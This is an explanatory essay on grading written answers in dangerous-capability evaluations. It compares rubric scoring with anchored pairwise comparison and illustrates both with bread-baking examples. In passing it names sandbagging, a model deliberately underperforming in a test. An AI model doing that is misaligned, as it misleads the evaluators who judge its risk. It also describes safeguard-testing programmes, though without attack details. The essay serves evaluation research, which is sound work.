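# Measuring uplift in dangerous-capability evaluations: rubric scoring and anchored pairwise comparison

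## What uplift means and how an answer becomes a score

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer systems or making a chemical or biological weapon. AI developers run such tests before they release a model, and government institutes and outside researchers run their own. The tests are meant to assess uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Measuring uplift directly means recruiting people, which is slow, so evaluators often ask the model for written instructions and grade the text instead. There are two published methods for grading it. In rubric scoring, a grader awards points for each criterion the answer meets on a rubric, a list of criteria that the evaluators fix in advance. In anchored comparison, a grader judges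 how much better or worse the answer is than an anchor answer, a fixed reference text. Both methods produce a number, and the hard part is working out how that number relates to uplift.

### A difference between two situations

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define harmful uplift as the marginal gain in a user's ability to cause harm, over and above what conventional tools already allow. They propose to measure it as a ratio:

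U = HAI / H

Here HAI is the performance of people working with the model, and H is the performance of people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. For example, if novices bake a decent loaf in 4 attempts out of 10 with cookbooks and the internet, and in 6 out of 10 with a model's help, then U is 1.5. Professional bakers might succeed 9 times out of 10 either way, so for them U is 1 and the model provides no uplift, even though it writes them the same recipe.

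The ratio doesn't reflect absolute success rates. A rise from 1 good loaf in 100 to 5 gives a U of 5, and so does a rise from 10 to 50. If novices never succeed unaided, H is zero and U becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) instead uses the difference between the two groups, and reserves its most serious rating for differences that are statistically significant and larger than a tenth of the scale. It also measures help with writing a new plan separately from help with improving an existing one, and uplift in one did not always come with uplift in the other.

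The effect of a model's help depends a good deal on what the user already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes each harmful outcome as a gate, the point at which the outcome becomes feasible for a given actor. Each actor already has part of a ladder towards the gate, made up of money, training, equipment and contacts, and a model can add rungs. A little advice may get a well-equipped laboratory through the gate, while a novice might gain many rungs and still be far from it, so the actor with the largest uplift may not pose the largest risk.

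The evaluator partly decides what else the user can consult. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's thresholds, which count only "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, used a fixed date instead. Its threshold for biology and chemistry concerned help to novices relative to "tools available in 2021", as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. If the baseline moves, a new model that only matches last year's free models provides no uplift, and every release can look harmless next to the one before. The same model might provide a lot of uplift over what was available in 2021. The 2021 baseline may not last, because OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face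 breach* (Constantin, 2026).

"Uplift" has no settled definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts the research institute RAND, which uses the word for any gain in human performance from AI, with the UK's AI Security Institute, which uses it for help to bad actors with real harmful tasks. OpenAI has also used it for one model version's improvement over another, a comparison that involves no people.

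### The chain from answer to risk

The direct way to measure uplift is a human uplift trial, which compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. In *Long-Form Tasks*, an account of methods at the UK institute, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink call such trials the gold standard, but also slow and expensive. Grading written answers is cheaper, but it relies on a chain of inferences instead of direct observation. The model writes an answer and a grader scores it. The score is taken as evidence of how useful the answer is, usefulness as evidence of what a person could do with it, and that in turn as evidence of risk. Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, described conclusions from tests as chains of this kind, and *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) follows Kane in requiring separate evidence for every step.

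Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, because an answer may understate what the model can do. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will score low for that reason alone. In tests published in September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took several scores from a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, and even that version occasionally refused. Vaccaro and colleagues mention another possible cause, sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. A model may also score low because it lacks relevant information. When Pencharz and colleagues gave one late-2024 model a set of relevant papers, its score rose by 30%, while a stronger model gained little from outside information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), performance depends so heavily on the prompt and the examples that it is difficult to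 prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task.

Next, the grader has to read the answer correctly. If a valid method is missing from the rubric, the grader will mark a good answer down. Pencharz and colleagues also found cases where their automatic grader credited answers with information they did not contain, and it could not check facts. Anthropic says that some criteria in one of its own automatic tests may exclude workable approaches and accept solutions that would fail.

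A correct count of points can still mislead about how useful an answer is. A bread recipe can meet nineteen of twenty criteria, but if the missing one is yeast, the bread won't rise. Evaluators can design the scoring so that one missing essential keeps the whole answer's score low, as Pencharz and colleagues do, but this works only for essentials that someone listed. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* points out that a score gives no evidence about parts of the work that nobody checked.

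Uplift also depends on the person using the model. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. A grader who reads only the finished text can't see either happen. Written tasks also omit trial and error, although Pencharz and colleagues think that fixing a failed experiment is likely to be a major bottleneck. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that accuracy on written tasks may not predict laboratory performance. CSIS cites one trial in which a model helped non-experts write plans and another in which models made no significant difference to laboratory work.

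Finally, a capable person poses a risk only if they also want to do harm, obtain materials, get past defences and have access to the model without its safeguards. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the probability that an attack succeeds with AI by the probability that it succeeds without it. Its forecast of more successful attacks assumes that attackers can get the AI and that defences do not improve. Some developers are cautious about inferring real-world risk from study results. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats a rubric-scored study with 20 participants as one piece of evidence, not as a measure of real-world capability.

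Kane's rule was that a chain of inferences is only as strong as its weakest link. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) adds that a chain can fail even when every link is sound, because the links may not connect. Suppose one study shows that professional bakers agree with an automatic grader about recipes, and another shows that novices bake better with a chatbot. Both may be right, but if the novices used a different model and asked their own questions, the second study does not extend the first, and neither shows that higher-scoring recipes lead to better loaves. Reynolds argues that two findings can be combined only if they match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or if separate evidence connects them. The paper's real example comes from law, where vendors advertised research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, but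 a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

### Why long answers need a judge

Multiple-choice tests avoid the grading problem because each question has a known right answer that a computer can check. But they leave out most of what helping someone involves. A correct answer about the temperature at which yeast dies doesn't show that a model can talk someone through their first loaf, with the steps in order and advice for when the dough doesn't rise.

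*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, correctly answered 60 to 75% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Yet earlier studies of a range of models had found no significant uplift over the internet alone. Those models are now old, so the studies don't show what current models can do, but they do show that a model can score high on a knowledge test without providing detectable uplift.

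Long-form tasks are an attempt to close that gap. Pencharz and colleagues ask a model for a step-by-step plan towards a broadly stated goal. They expect a good answer to run to more than 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with about 300 for a short question. They think a perfect answer would take a human expert several hours. Such a task has many correct solutions, so a human or automated grader has to judge each answer rather than check it against an answer key.

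Human experts can grade the answers, but they are scarce and they disagree. In Anthropic's September 2026 tests, two specialists in one field rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and a third gave it zero. The alternative is a judge model, a language model that reads the candidate answer along with grading instructions and returns a verdict. It is cheap and can grade the same answer repeatedly. Pencharz and colleagues run theirs ten times on each answer and take the median.

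Pencharz and colleagues also had experts regrade a small sample of answers to a harmless plant science task, all of which the judge model had called feasible. The experts marked down more than 70% of them, often because the judge model had accepted a generic component where the rubric required a specific one. This is not an overall error rate, because the sample left out answers that the judge model had failed, some of which may have been good. Elsewhere, Pencharz and colleagues report a strong correlation between the judge model's grades and expert grades, but only after rewriting the rubric and grading prompt several times, and little of that work carried over to new tasks.

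### Absolute and relative scores

Rubric scoring gives an absolute score by counting points, so a recipe might earn 14 out of 20. Anchored comparison gives a relative score by judging the recipe against another one, such as the version in a particular cookbook, and might rate it somewhat better. The published form of anchored comparison uses a scale from 0 to 8.

A score of 14 out of 20 means little by itself, because it depends on which criteria the rubric includes, how they are weighted and how strict the grader was. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the related complaint, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November 2026 tests, that the numbers rise from model to model and it is unclear what number would have triggered a stricter threshold. A relative score compares a candidate answer with anchor answers, so its meaning depends on how good the anchors are. Parity, the score at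 which the candidate is judged as good as the anchors, is alarming if the anchors are excellent but trivial if they are poor.

The distinction blurs in practice. Anthropic's expert raters score uplift on a fixed scale that runs from nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search to the rare insight of a world-leading expert, so each point on this absolute scale is itself a comparison. In the November tests, graders estimated how many working days the same work would have taken without the model. This addresses the counterfactual more directly but relies on the graders' guesses.

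Uplift compares what people achieve, so an anchored score, which compares two texts, is not necessarily closer to uplift just because both are comparisons. For example, a recipe far better than the cookbook's gives no uplift to a baker who would have managed perfectly well with the cookbook.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. An oven thermometer that always reads 20 degrees too high is perfectly reliable, but its readings are wrong. Validity means measuring the right thing, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is supposed to measure. Noise is the random variation that appears when evaluators sample answers, gradings or tasks again. It makes a score less reliable, and averaging over more samples reduces it. Averaging doesn't remove bias, which is systematic error,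 so the median of ten lenient gradings is still lenient.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that some judge models are consistent but biased. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models on general-purpose benchmarks. To detect position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears, they showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far one position's win rate departed from one half. Two judge models had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10. The worse of the two had a bias of 0.192, meaning that one position won about 69% of the time. Several stronger judge models stayed below 0.02, so the bias is not inevitable, but it is worth testing for. The benchmarks did not involve dangerous capabilities, so the exact figures may not carry over to evaluations that do.

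A common check on validity is the agreement rate, the share of answer pairs in which a grading method prefers the same answer as human experts. It flatters the judge, since a coin toss between two answers would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect by chance. On one benchmark of human preferences, the judge model with the highest kappa in the study by Norman and colleagues matched people 85% of the time and had a kappa of only 0.51.

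Researchers have studied the repeatability of judge models extensively and their construct validity much less, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025). This is probably because repeating a grading takes only computing time, while checking its validity takes an outside standard, such as an actual loaf of bread when the task is baking. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that a score is valid only for a particular interpretation, and that broader interpretations need more evidence. For example, a rubric score could be a valid measure of how complete a recipe is but a bad measure of whether a novice will manage to bake bread with it.

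### Why tasks and rubrics stay secret

Outsiders can check little of this for hazardous subjects, because evaluators often withhold the tasks and rubrics. They do this mainly for safety. A rubric lists what a correct answer must contain, so a detailed rubric for a harmful task would be a partial set of instructions. Another reason is that published questions may end up in training data, and later models may then score well from memory. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts its tests into public ones, private ones on dual-use skills and private ones on high-risk work.

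Secrecy makes evaluations harder to run and to check, even for other evaluators. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* used benchmark scores as a proxy for uplift partly for lack of access to more hazardous private test sets. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that many attempts to draw harmful outputs from models are conducted in private and reported in terse summaries that nobody could reproduce. Outsiders may learn the score, and perhaps how often the judge model agreed with experts, but without seeing the rubric they can't tell whether it omits a workable method or rewards an irrelevant detail.

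Some proposals take a middle course. CSIS wants developers to disclose enough about methods and limitations to allow auditing, but nothing that would enable misuse. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes keep plans for uplift trials in access-controlled repositories, where independent reviewers could examine the methods before data collection starts.

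## How rubric scoring works

A rubric breaks the hard question of how good a long answer is into many smaller ones. Published rubrics differ mainly in where the criteria come from and how the grader combines them. Some evaluators extract criteria from a strong model's answers, while others ask experts to write them. Some give the judge model the whole rubric at once, and others give it one criterion at a time. The same answer can easily score high under some of these choices and low under others.

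### Keyword lists drawn from model answers

Anthropic needed an efficient way to tell whether its safeguards were keeping detailed harmful information out of a model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the rubrics the company used. For each test question, the evaluators collect five answers from a helpful-only model. A language model picks out the specific terms in each answer and groups them by topic, typically 8 to 18 per answer. The terms that recur across the answers become the rubric.

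If the question were about baking bread and four of the five answers said to let the dough rise until it doubles, that step would become a topic, but a tray of water for steam, mentioned in only one answer, would not. A candidate answer earns one point for each topic on which it matches at least one listed term, so describing risen dough in three ways still earns one point. The rubric leaves out words from the question so that an answer can't score by repeating it.

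An answer from the helpful-only model usually covers about two-thirds of the topics in the combined rubric, so Sharma and colleagues set their pass marks relative to that model's average score rather than to full marks. In a programme that paid outsiders to test the safeguards, an answer passed if it scored at least half that average. If the rubric had 12 topics and the average was 8, an answer would need to cover 4. They also reported results for a stricter standard, which required a level of detail similar to the helpful-only model's, or about 8 topics in this example.

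The results depended heavily on the pass mark. Outsiders submitted 113 reports, each an attempt to get answers to ten questions. Nine reports passed on more than six questions at the half mark, but none passed on more than five at the stricter mark.

Later automated tests required only a quarter of the average, with a minimum of two topics, but added a second check. A language model used the question, the answer and the topic count to classify whether the answer covered enough to address the question. Separating this step from the counting reduced the number of answers that the system flagged as harmful but people then found harmless.

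These pass marks measure how much of an unrestricted model's answer gets through, which is sensible for testing a safeguard but isn't the same as measuring uplift. If the unrestricted model's answer is useless, a candidate answer can match it completely and be just as useless. If all five sample answers share a mistake, the mistake can become a rubric item and earn a point. A candidate answer that goes beyond what the unrestricted model can produce gets no credit for the extra content.

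Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics did not reliably distinguish harmless background knowledge from information that someone could act on, which can cause errors in both directions. They also believe that many of the higher-scoring answers were much less helpful than the helpful-only model's, and scored well partly because they were long.

### Guidance written by experts

Experts can list what a plan needs in order to work, whether or not models usually mention it. For the long-form tasks of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Pencharz and colleagues arrange these requirements into levels from 0 to 10, each of which includes all the requirements of the levels below. The judge model checks the levels in ascending order, stops when the answer fails a requirement, and returns the last level that the answer fully met.

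The levels are meant to track the chance that a plan would succeed if someone followed it as written. A score of 10 means near-certain success. A plan that scores below 5 lacks a fundamental component and would fail without a correction, so Pencharz and colleagues call plans that score 5 or more "feasible".

Stopping at the first failure discards information about everything after it. Two plans may both score 2 because they lack the same component, even though adding it would take one to 3 and the other to 8. The judge model therefore also awards partial credits, treating the requirements from all the levels as a single list in which each item is worth 1 to 4 points, depending on its importance and difficulty. A plan with high partial credits and a low ladder score may be one correction away from working, although someone would still have to find that correction.

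Pencharz and colleagues were also considering grading each subgoal (one of the few main steps of a task) separately. The evaluators could then multiply the subgoals' chances of success to estimate the chance of completing the whole task. Four subgoals with an 80% chance each would give 41%. This assumes the chances are independent, which seems doubtful since a single misunderstanding could spoil several steps.

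The results depend heavily on where the experts place each requirement, and Pencharz and colleagues relied on a small group of experts to set the feasibility threshold and the likelihoods. As a check, they asked two experts to grade five answers per task, chosen at random from those the judge model called feasible. In the plant science task, the experts marked down most of these answers, but they followed the rubric's wording closely and did not use their own discretion. The result therefore shows that the judge model applied the rubric too leniently, but not whether the plans would have worked.

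Once the evaluators know about such a disagreement, they can fix the rubric. They can drop the requirement to name a specific component if the experts decide it doesn't matter, or state that a generic component is wrong if the experts decide it does. Pencharz and colleagues found these problems hard to foresee, because they tend to appear only when newer models write more detailed answers.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a later version of the method, which kept the ten-point scale and the threshold at 5, used two models as graders, and added laboratory trials of selected plans to validate the scores. These trials are better evidence than agreement between graders because their results don't depend on how anyone reads a rubric. Checking whether 5 is the right threshold would also require trying plans that scored just below it.

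RAND's automated grader also relies on guidance from experts, but uses checklists. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had a judge model score written instructions for common laboratory procedures. A follow-up, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), describes the underlying set of 48 questions. Each question has its own checklist of 1 to 22 criteria. If the criteria count equally, an answer that misses one loses its whole score on the shortest checklist but less than 5% on the longest, so an average across questions combines scores that mean rather different things.

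Persaud and colleagues tested 11 models. The top scorers, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now very old. The study's preliminary finding was that the judge model scored answers about as well as human experts using the same rubrics, but the researchers say a decisive conclusion needs a more rigorous study of the judge's accuracy. They also identify clarity and the sequence of steps as difficulties in designing the rubrics. Sequence is hard for any checklist to capture, because a recipe that says to bake the dough before kneading it still contains both steps and would receive both points unless a criterion specified the order.

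### Separate criteria graded one at a time

A judge model can also grade each criterion separately, so that a good impression of the whole answer is less likely to influence the verdict on each part. Several recent benchmarks do this, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. Dev and colleagues got their best results overall with the whole rubric in a single prompt.

*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests ordinary laboratory skills. In each of its 149 tasks, a model must adapt a published laboratory procedure to a new purpose. The evaluators compared 96 published procedures with versions that scientists had modified for real work on Benchling, a platform for laboratory scientists, and turned the differences into questions and weighted criteria. At least two scientists with relevant PhDs reviewed each task, and the evaluators kept only highly rated tasks.

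The criteria are based on a change that a scientist actually made, which is a firmer basis than an expert's guess about what somebody might need to change. But other changes might also have worked. Sivakumar and colleagues found that models did comparatively badly on tasks that required judging which approach an expert would consider most likely or best. The models may have lost some of those points for reasonable choices that differed from the scientist's, although the expert reviewers should have caught the worst cases.

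The judge model sees each criterion separately and gives it 0, 1 or 2, where 1 is partial credit. The score is then

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ 2wᵢ

where sᵢ is the mark for criterion i and wᵢ is its weight. For example, an answer that gets full marks on a criterion of weight 3, partial credit on one of weight 2 and nothing on one of weight 1 scores (6 + 2 + 0) / 12, or 67%. Sivakumar and colleagues chose such a coarse scale to make the judge model's marks more stable.

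Claude Opus 5 came first with 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. When the evaluators counted only the best of ten attempts at each task, Claude Opus 5 reached 75.3%. That is an upper bound, since a real user would have to pick the best answer without seeing the rubric. Refusals scored zero, and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which came last, refused 7.1% of requests, which lowered its score.

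The judge model was GPT-5.6 Terra, which was also one of the nine models under test. Sivakumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 tasks as a check. The two judges gave exactly the same mark 81.2% of the time and almost never differed by more than one level, but Claude Opus 5 was more lenient, and the average score rose from 41.4% to 47.1%. Sivakumar and colleagues describe the differences between graders as not significant in the main text, but the confidence interval in the appendix runs from 3.8 to 7.8 percentage points, which excludes zero. The ranking of the models barely changed. A comparison between two models graded by the same judge is therefore more reliable than a single rubric score, which is hard to interpret without knowing which model was the judge.

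*BenchBench-Protocol* doesn't measure whether the advice improves real experiments, and it has no scores from human experts on the same tasks. It also gives the model only a single turn, so the model can't ask the user what equipment they have.

*LifeSciBench*, a larger benchmark from OpenAI by Liu, Ho and colleagues, shows how partial credit can mislead. It has 750 research tasks with an average of 25 criteria each, and an answer passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points. The best model earned 57.6% of the points on average but passed only 36.1% of the tasks. On 109 tasks, it earned at least half of the points but passed less than a fifth of the time. Liu and colleagues attribute this to answers that were partly plausible but missed a constraint, used the wrong evidence or left a calculation incomplete. Someone following instructions usually needs every essential step to be right,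 so the pass rate is probably closer to what matters for uplift, though an answer can earn 70% of the points and still contain a mistake that makes the whole procedure fail.

Liu and colleagues also had reviewers check that the question asked for what each criterion required. This check guards against problems like the one in AISI's plant science task, where the prompt was very general but the rubric required a specific component.

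Criteria can also penalise an answer for bad advice, as some in *LifeSciBench* do. Two medical benchmarks spell out how the deductions work. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets out the arithmetic of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, in which each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points:

score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available

A harmful suggestion lowers the numerator but not the denominator, and a result below zero counts as zero. The judge model grades one criterion per call, as *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) documents, and is instructed to decide only whether the answer meets that criterion, not whether the answer is good. A good answer should fail the negative criteria, so a judge model that confused meeting a criterion with being good would penalise the wrong answers.

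*PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, also allows deductions of up to 10 points for misleading content. Its design rules call for criteria written in complete sentences, with full credit or none wherever possible. The rubric writers test their criteria on several AI-generated answers to see whether the wording is clear.

### A burnt loaf that scores 8 out of 10

Suppose a rubric for a basic white loaf has ten criteria, each worth one point. A candidate answer gives sound advice on the dough, then tells the reader to bake it at 300°C for 40 minutes.

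| Criterion | Met? |
|---|---|
| Lists flour, water, yeast and salt | Yes |
| Gives quantities by weight | Yes |
| Explains how to knead the dough | Yes |
| Lets the dough rise until it doubles | Yes |
| Shapes the dough and puts it in a tin | Yes |
| Lets the dough rise a second time | Yes |
| Preheats the oven | Yes |
| Bakes at 200 to 230°C | No |
| Bakes for 30 to 40 minutes | Yes |
| Explains how to tell when the loaf is done | No |

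The answer scores 8 out of 10, enough to clear a 70% pass mark, but anyone who follows it will burn the loaf. It also doesn't explain how to check the loaf, which might have helped the reader rescue it. The grader made no mistakes, but adding up the points makes the oven temperature worth exactly as much as the second rise, and lets good advice on kneading compensate for a temperature that ruins the bread.

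The scoring rules above offer several remedies:

- **A heavier weight.** If the temperature is worth 6 points and everything else 1, the answer earns 8 points out of 15, or 53%.
- **A negative criterion.** If a temperature above 250°C costs 5 points, the answer drops to 3 out of 10.
- **A required item.** If a ladder like AISI's puts a workable temperature at level 5, the answer can't score more than 4, however good the rest is.

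All of these depend on someone having thought to check the oven temperature. Suppose another answer gets the oven temperature right but says to stir the yeast into boiling water. This kills the yeast, and the dough never rises. No criterion mentions the water temperature, so the answer loses only one point, for not explaining when the loaf is done, and scores 9.

The remedies also make mistakes in the rubric more damaging. Some bakers start a loaf at 250°C and turn the oven down after ten minutes, which works well. A strict grader would take one point off their recipe under the simple rubric, but would call it infeasible under the ladder.

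### The case for rubrics

Much of the problem in the burnt loaf example comes from reading only the total score. The individual marks show that the oven temperature was wrong. A single overall grade of "fairly good" would hide that error more thoroughly. The best argument for rubrics is probably that an evaluator can report the marks on the essential items separately, and a sceptical reader can ask which points the answer lost.

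Item-by-item marks also make it possible to audit the grading. AISI's experts could trace much of their disagreement with the judge model to one requirement. Sivakumar and colleagues could measure how often two judge models gave the same mark because both used the same criteria. Experts can review the criteria before any model takes the test, as they did for *BenchBench-Protocol* and *LifeSciBench*. For hazardous subjects, though, mostly insiders can carry out these audits.

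Rubric scoring also has a cost advantage. Writing a good rubric takes a lot of expert time, but a judge model can then apply it to thousands of answers. Dev and colleagues estimate that their best judge model cost over a thousand times less than human graders without expertise. Evaluators can also keep old answers and rescore them when somebody finds a mistake in the rubric. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of a rubric change for a change in the models.

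## How anchored pairwise comparison works

Rubric scoring requires somebody to say in advance what a good answer contains. Anchored comparison avoids this by having a grader judge which of two answers is better, and by how much. Psychologists used paired comparisons a century ago to measure things without a natural unit, such as the quality of handwriting, and exam researchers later proposed them as a replacement for marking.

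### Comparing two things instead of rating one

Most people would struggle to say how much a loaf of bread weighs but could easily tell which of two loaves is heavier. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, say that comparative judgement is based on the assumption that people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they rate one on its own.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to turn comparisons into a scale. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), starts from the observation that the same person may judge the same pair differently on different occasions. If two loaves are nearly equal, a judge will sometimes prefer one and sometimes the other. If one is much better, the judge will almost always prefer it. The share of judgements that favour a loaf therefore shows how far apart the two are. In the simplest version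 of the law, which assumes that the apparent quality of every item fluctuates independently and by the same amount,

S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two items on the scale, and x₁₂ is the number of standard deviations on a normal curve that corresponds to the share of judgements favouring the first. If judges prefer the first loaf 84% of the time, x₁₂ is about 1 and the loaves are about 1.4 units apart. If they prefer it 50% of the time, the distance is zero. Thurstone thought this version was good enough only for rather coarse scaling.

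Researchers now generally use the Bradley–Terry model, which is easier to compute:

P(A beats B) = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

Here a and b are the scores of the two items. Software finds the scores that best fit all the comparisons. In an example from Jones and Davies, a piece of student work scoring 1.65 has a 91% chance of beating one scoring −0.72.

The exam researcher Alastair Pollitt wanted to replace marking with this method. In *Let’s stop marking exams*, Pollitt (2004) argues that examiners who rate an essay against a written standard are really comparing it with essays they remember or imagine, which differ from one examiner to the next. When an examiner compares two actual essays, their personal standard cancels out, because a harsh examiner thinks less of both but should still prefer the same one. Pollitt also doubted that adding up many small marks would lead to the right overall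 judgement, a worry similar to the one about the burnt loaf that scored 8 out of 10. In *Comparative judgement for assessment*, Pollitt (2012) argues that comparison is closer to the holistic judgement that people presumably relied on before marking became common, little more than two centuries ago.

The method can produce very consistent rankings. In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012), 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays in pairs. The resulting ranking had a reliability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. However, the software chose pairs based on earlier results, and Jones and Davies warn that this can inflate the reliability figure.

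It is less clear that the individual judgements are any better. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* suggests that the benefit may come from collecting more judgements and using statistics to even out differences between harsh and lenient judges. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, complain that advocates rarely cite evidence for the psychological claim beyond the work of Thurstone and the psychologist Donald Laming. Laming wrote that all judgements are comparisons, but added that they are "little better than ordinal", meaning that people can put things in order but can't say much about the distances between them. Thurstone's judges also looked at things they could take in almost at once, while someone comparing two long essays has to remember the first while reading the second. Jones and Inglis (2023),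 in *The validity of comparative judgement*, responded to this critique by summarising findings from a decade of research on the method.

Few studies have tested pairwise comparison directly against rubric scoring. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers graded answers to 30 legal tasks both ways. The answers came in three versions of deliberately different quality, and the lawyers' comparisons recovered the intended order much better than their rubric scores did. Judge models showed the same pattern, which matters because a psychological argument about people may not apply to them. The cancelling of a judge's severity is a matter of arithmetic, so it should work for any judge, human or model, that is equally harsh on both answers.

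### Why evaluators use a fixed anchor

Comparing every item with every other quickly becomes a lot of work. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 10 recipes make 45 pairs, but 1,000 recipes make 499,500. Exam researchers therefore judge only a sample of the pairs. Jones and Davies give a common guideline of ten comparisons per item, which would mean 10,000 comparisons for the 1,000 recipes. The 564 geography essays made 158,766 possible pairs, and the judges needed only about 2% of them.

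Evaluators of language models usually reduce the number of comparisons by comparing every model with the same one, called the anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 22 models answering 750 questions. Comparing every pair of models takes 173,250 comparisons per judge, while comparing them all with the anchor takes 16,500.

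A fixed anchor also makes it easier to add models later. An evaluator only has to compare the new model's answers with the anchor's, and the older models' scores don't change. This helps developers track progress from one release to the next, provided the judge model and its instructions also stay the same.

The usual way to summarise the results is a win rate:

win rate = (1/N) Σ vᵢ

where N is the number of questions and vᵢ is 1 if the model's answer to question i beats the anchor's answer, 0.5 if they tie and 0 if it loses. A model that wins on 5 baking questions out of 10, ties on 2 and loses on 3 has a win rate of (5 + 1 + 0) / 10, or 60%.

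The win rate doesn't reflect the size of each win. Suppose a model gives slightly clearer recipes than the anchor on six questions, but recipes that would ruin the bread on the other four. Its win rate is also 60%, but a baker would be better off with the anchor. The judges used by Don-Yehiya and colleagues distinguished slight wins from clear ones, but the win rate counts both as 1.

Using a single anchor also requires assuming that the judge's preferences are transitive. If recipe A beats the anchor and the anchor beats recipe B, the evaluator concludes that A is better than B without comparing them. But a judge might prefer A to the anchor for its clearer steps, the anchor to B for its more accurate quantities, and B to A for some third reason. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that transitivity does not hold in general, and they assume only that it holds to some extent.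 They also found that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge model, and that very strong and very weak anchors give the least information.

### Scoring an answer subgoal by subgoal

The published method for dangerous-capability evaluations comes from Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*. They first used keyword rubrics like those of Sharma and colleagues, but found that these often missed small mistakes that made a whole answer useless. They then kept the fixed anchor but scored parts of the task instead of recording a win, tie or loss.

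First, a language model reads several anchor answers to a task and picks out three or four subgoals they share. It gives each subgoal a percentage weight, and the weights add up to 100%. Kaunismaa and colleagues call these weights importance percentages, although the model bases them on roughly how much of the anchor answers' text each subgoal takes up. This could understate the importance of a step that is short to describe but easy to get wrong in a way that ruins the whole attempt.

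The judge model then reads the candidate answer next to one anchor answer. It looks for technical differences and considers which answer handles each one better and how much the difference matters. The criteria emphasise accuracy, detail and whether the steps make sense in the order given, and exclude style. The judge scores both answers on every subgoal from 1 (very unlikely to work without major changes) to 5 (very likely to work as written). It then takes the weighted average of each answer's scores.

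The evaluators subtract the anchor's average from the candidate's, which gives a number between −4 and +4. Adding 4 turns this into a score from 0 to 8:

score = 4 + (candidate's average − anchor's average)

The score is 4, or parity, when the two averages are equal. The evaluators repeat the comparison with other anchor answers (ten per task) and average the results. They also have the judge model grade the same pair several times, mainly because it sometimes invents facts, and averaging the grades limits the effect of any one invention.

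Kaunismaa and colleagues report that anchored pairwise comparison agreed with experts more often than their rubric scores did. The method differs considerably from comparative judgement in schools, where many people each make quick holistic choices between essays and a statistical model builds the scale from how often each essay wins. In anchored comparison, a judge model writes a long analysis and marks both answers on a fixed scale. The comparison comes partly from the judge seeing both texts together and partly from subtracting one mark from the other. The reliability of exam rankings is therefore only weak evidence about this method.

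### A loaf that scores 3.0

Suppose the task is to bake a white loaf, and the subgoals are making the dough, letting it rise and baking it. The candidate recipe uses far too little water but is otherwise about as good as the anchor recipe. The judge model gives these scores:

| Subgoal | Weight | Candidate | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the dough | 50% | 2 | 4 |
| Let it rise | 30% | 4 | 4 |
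| Bake it | 20% | 3 | 3 |
| **Weighted average** | | **2.8** | **3.8** |

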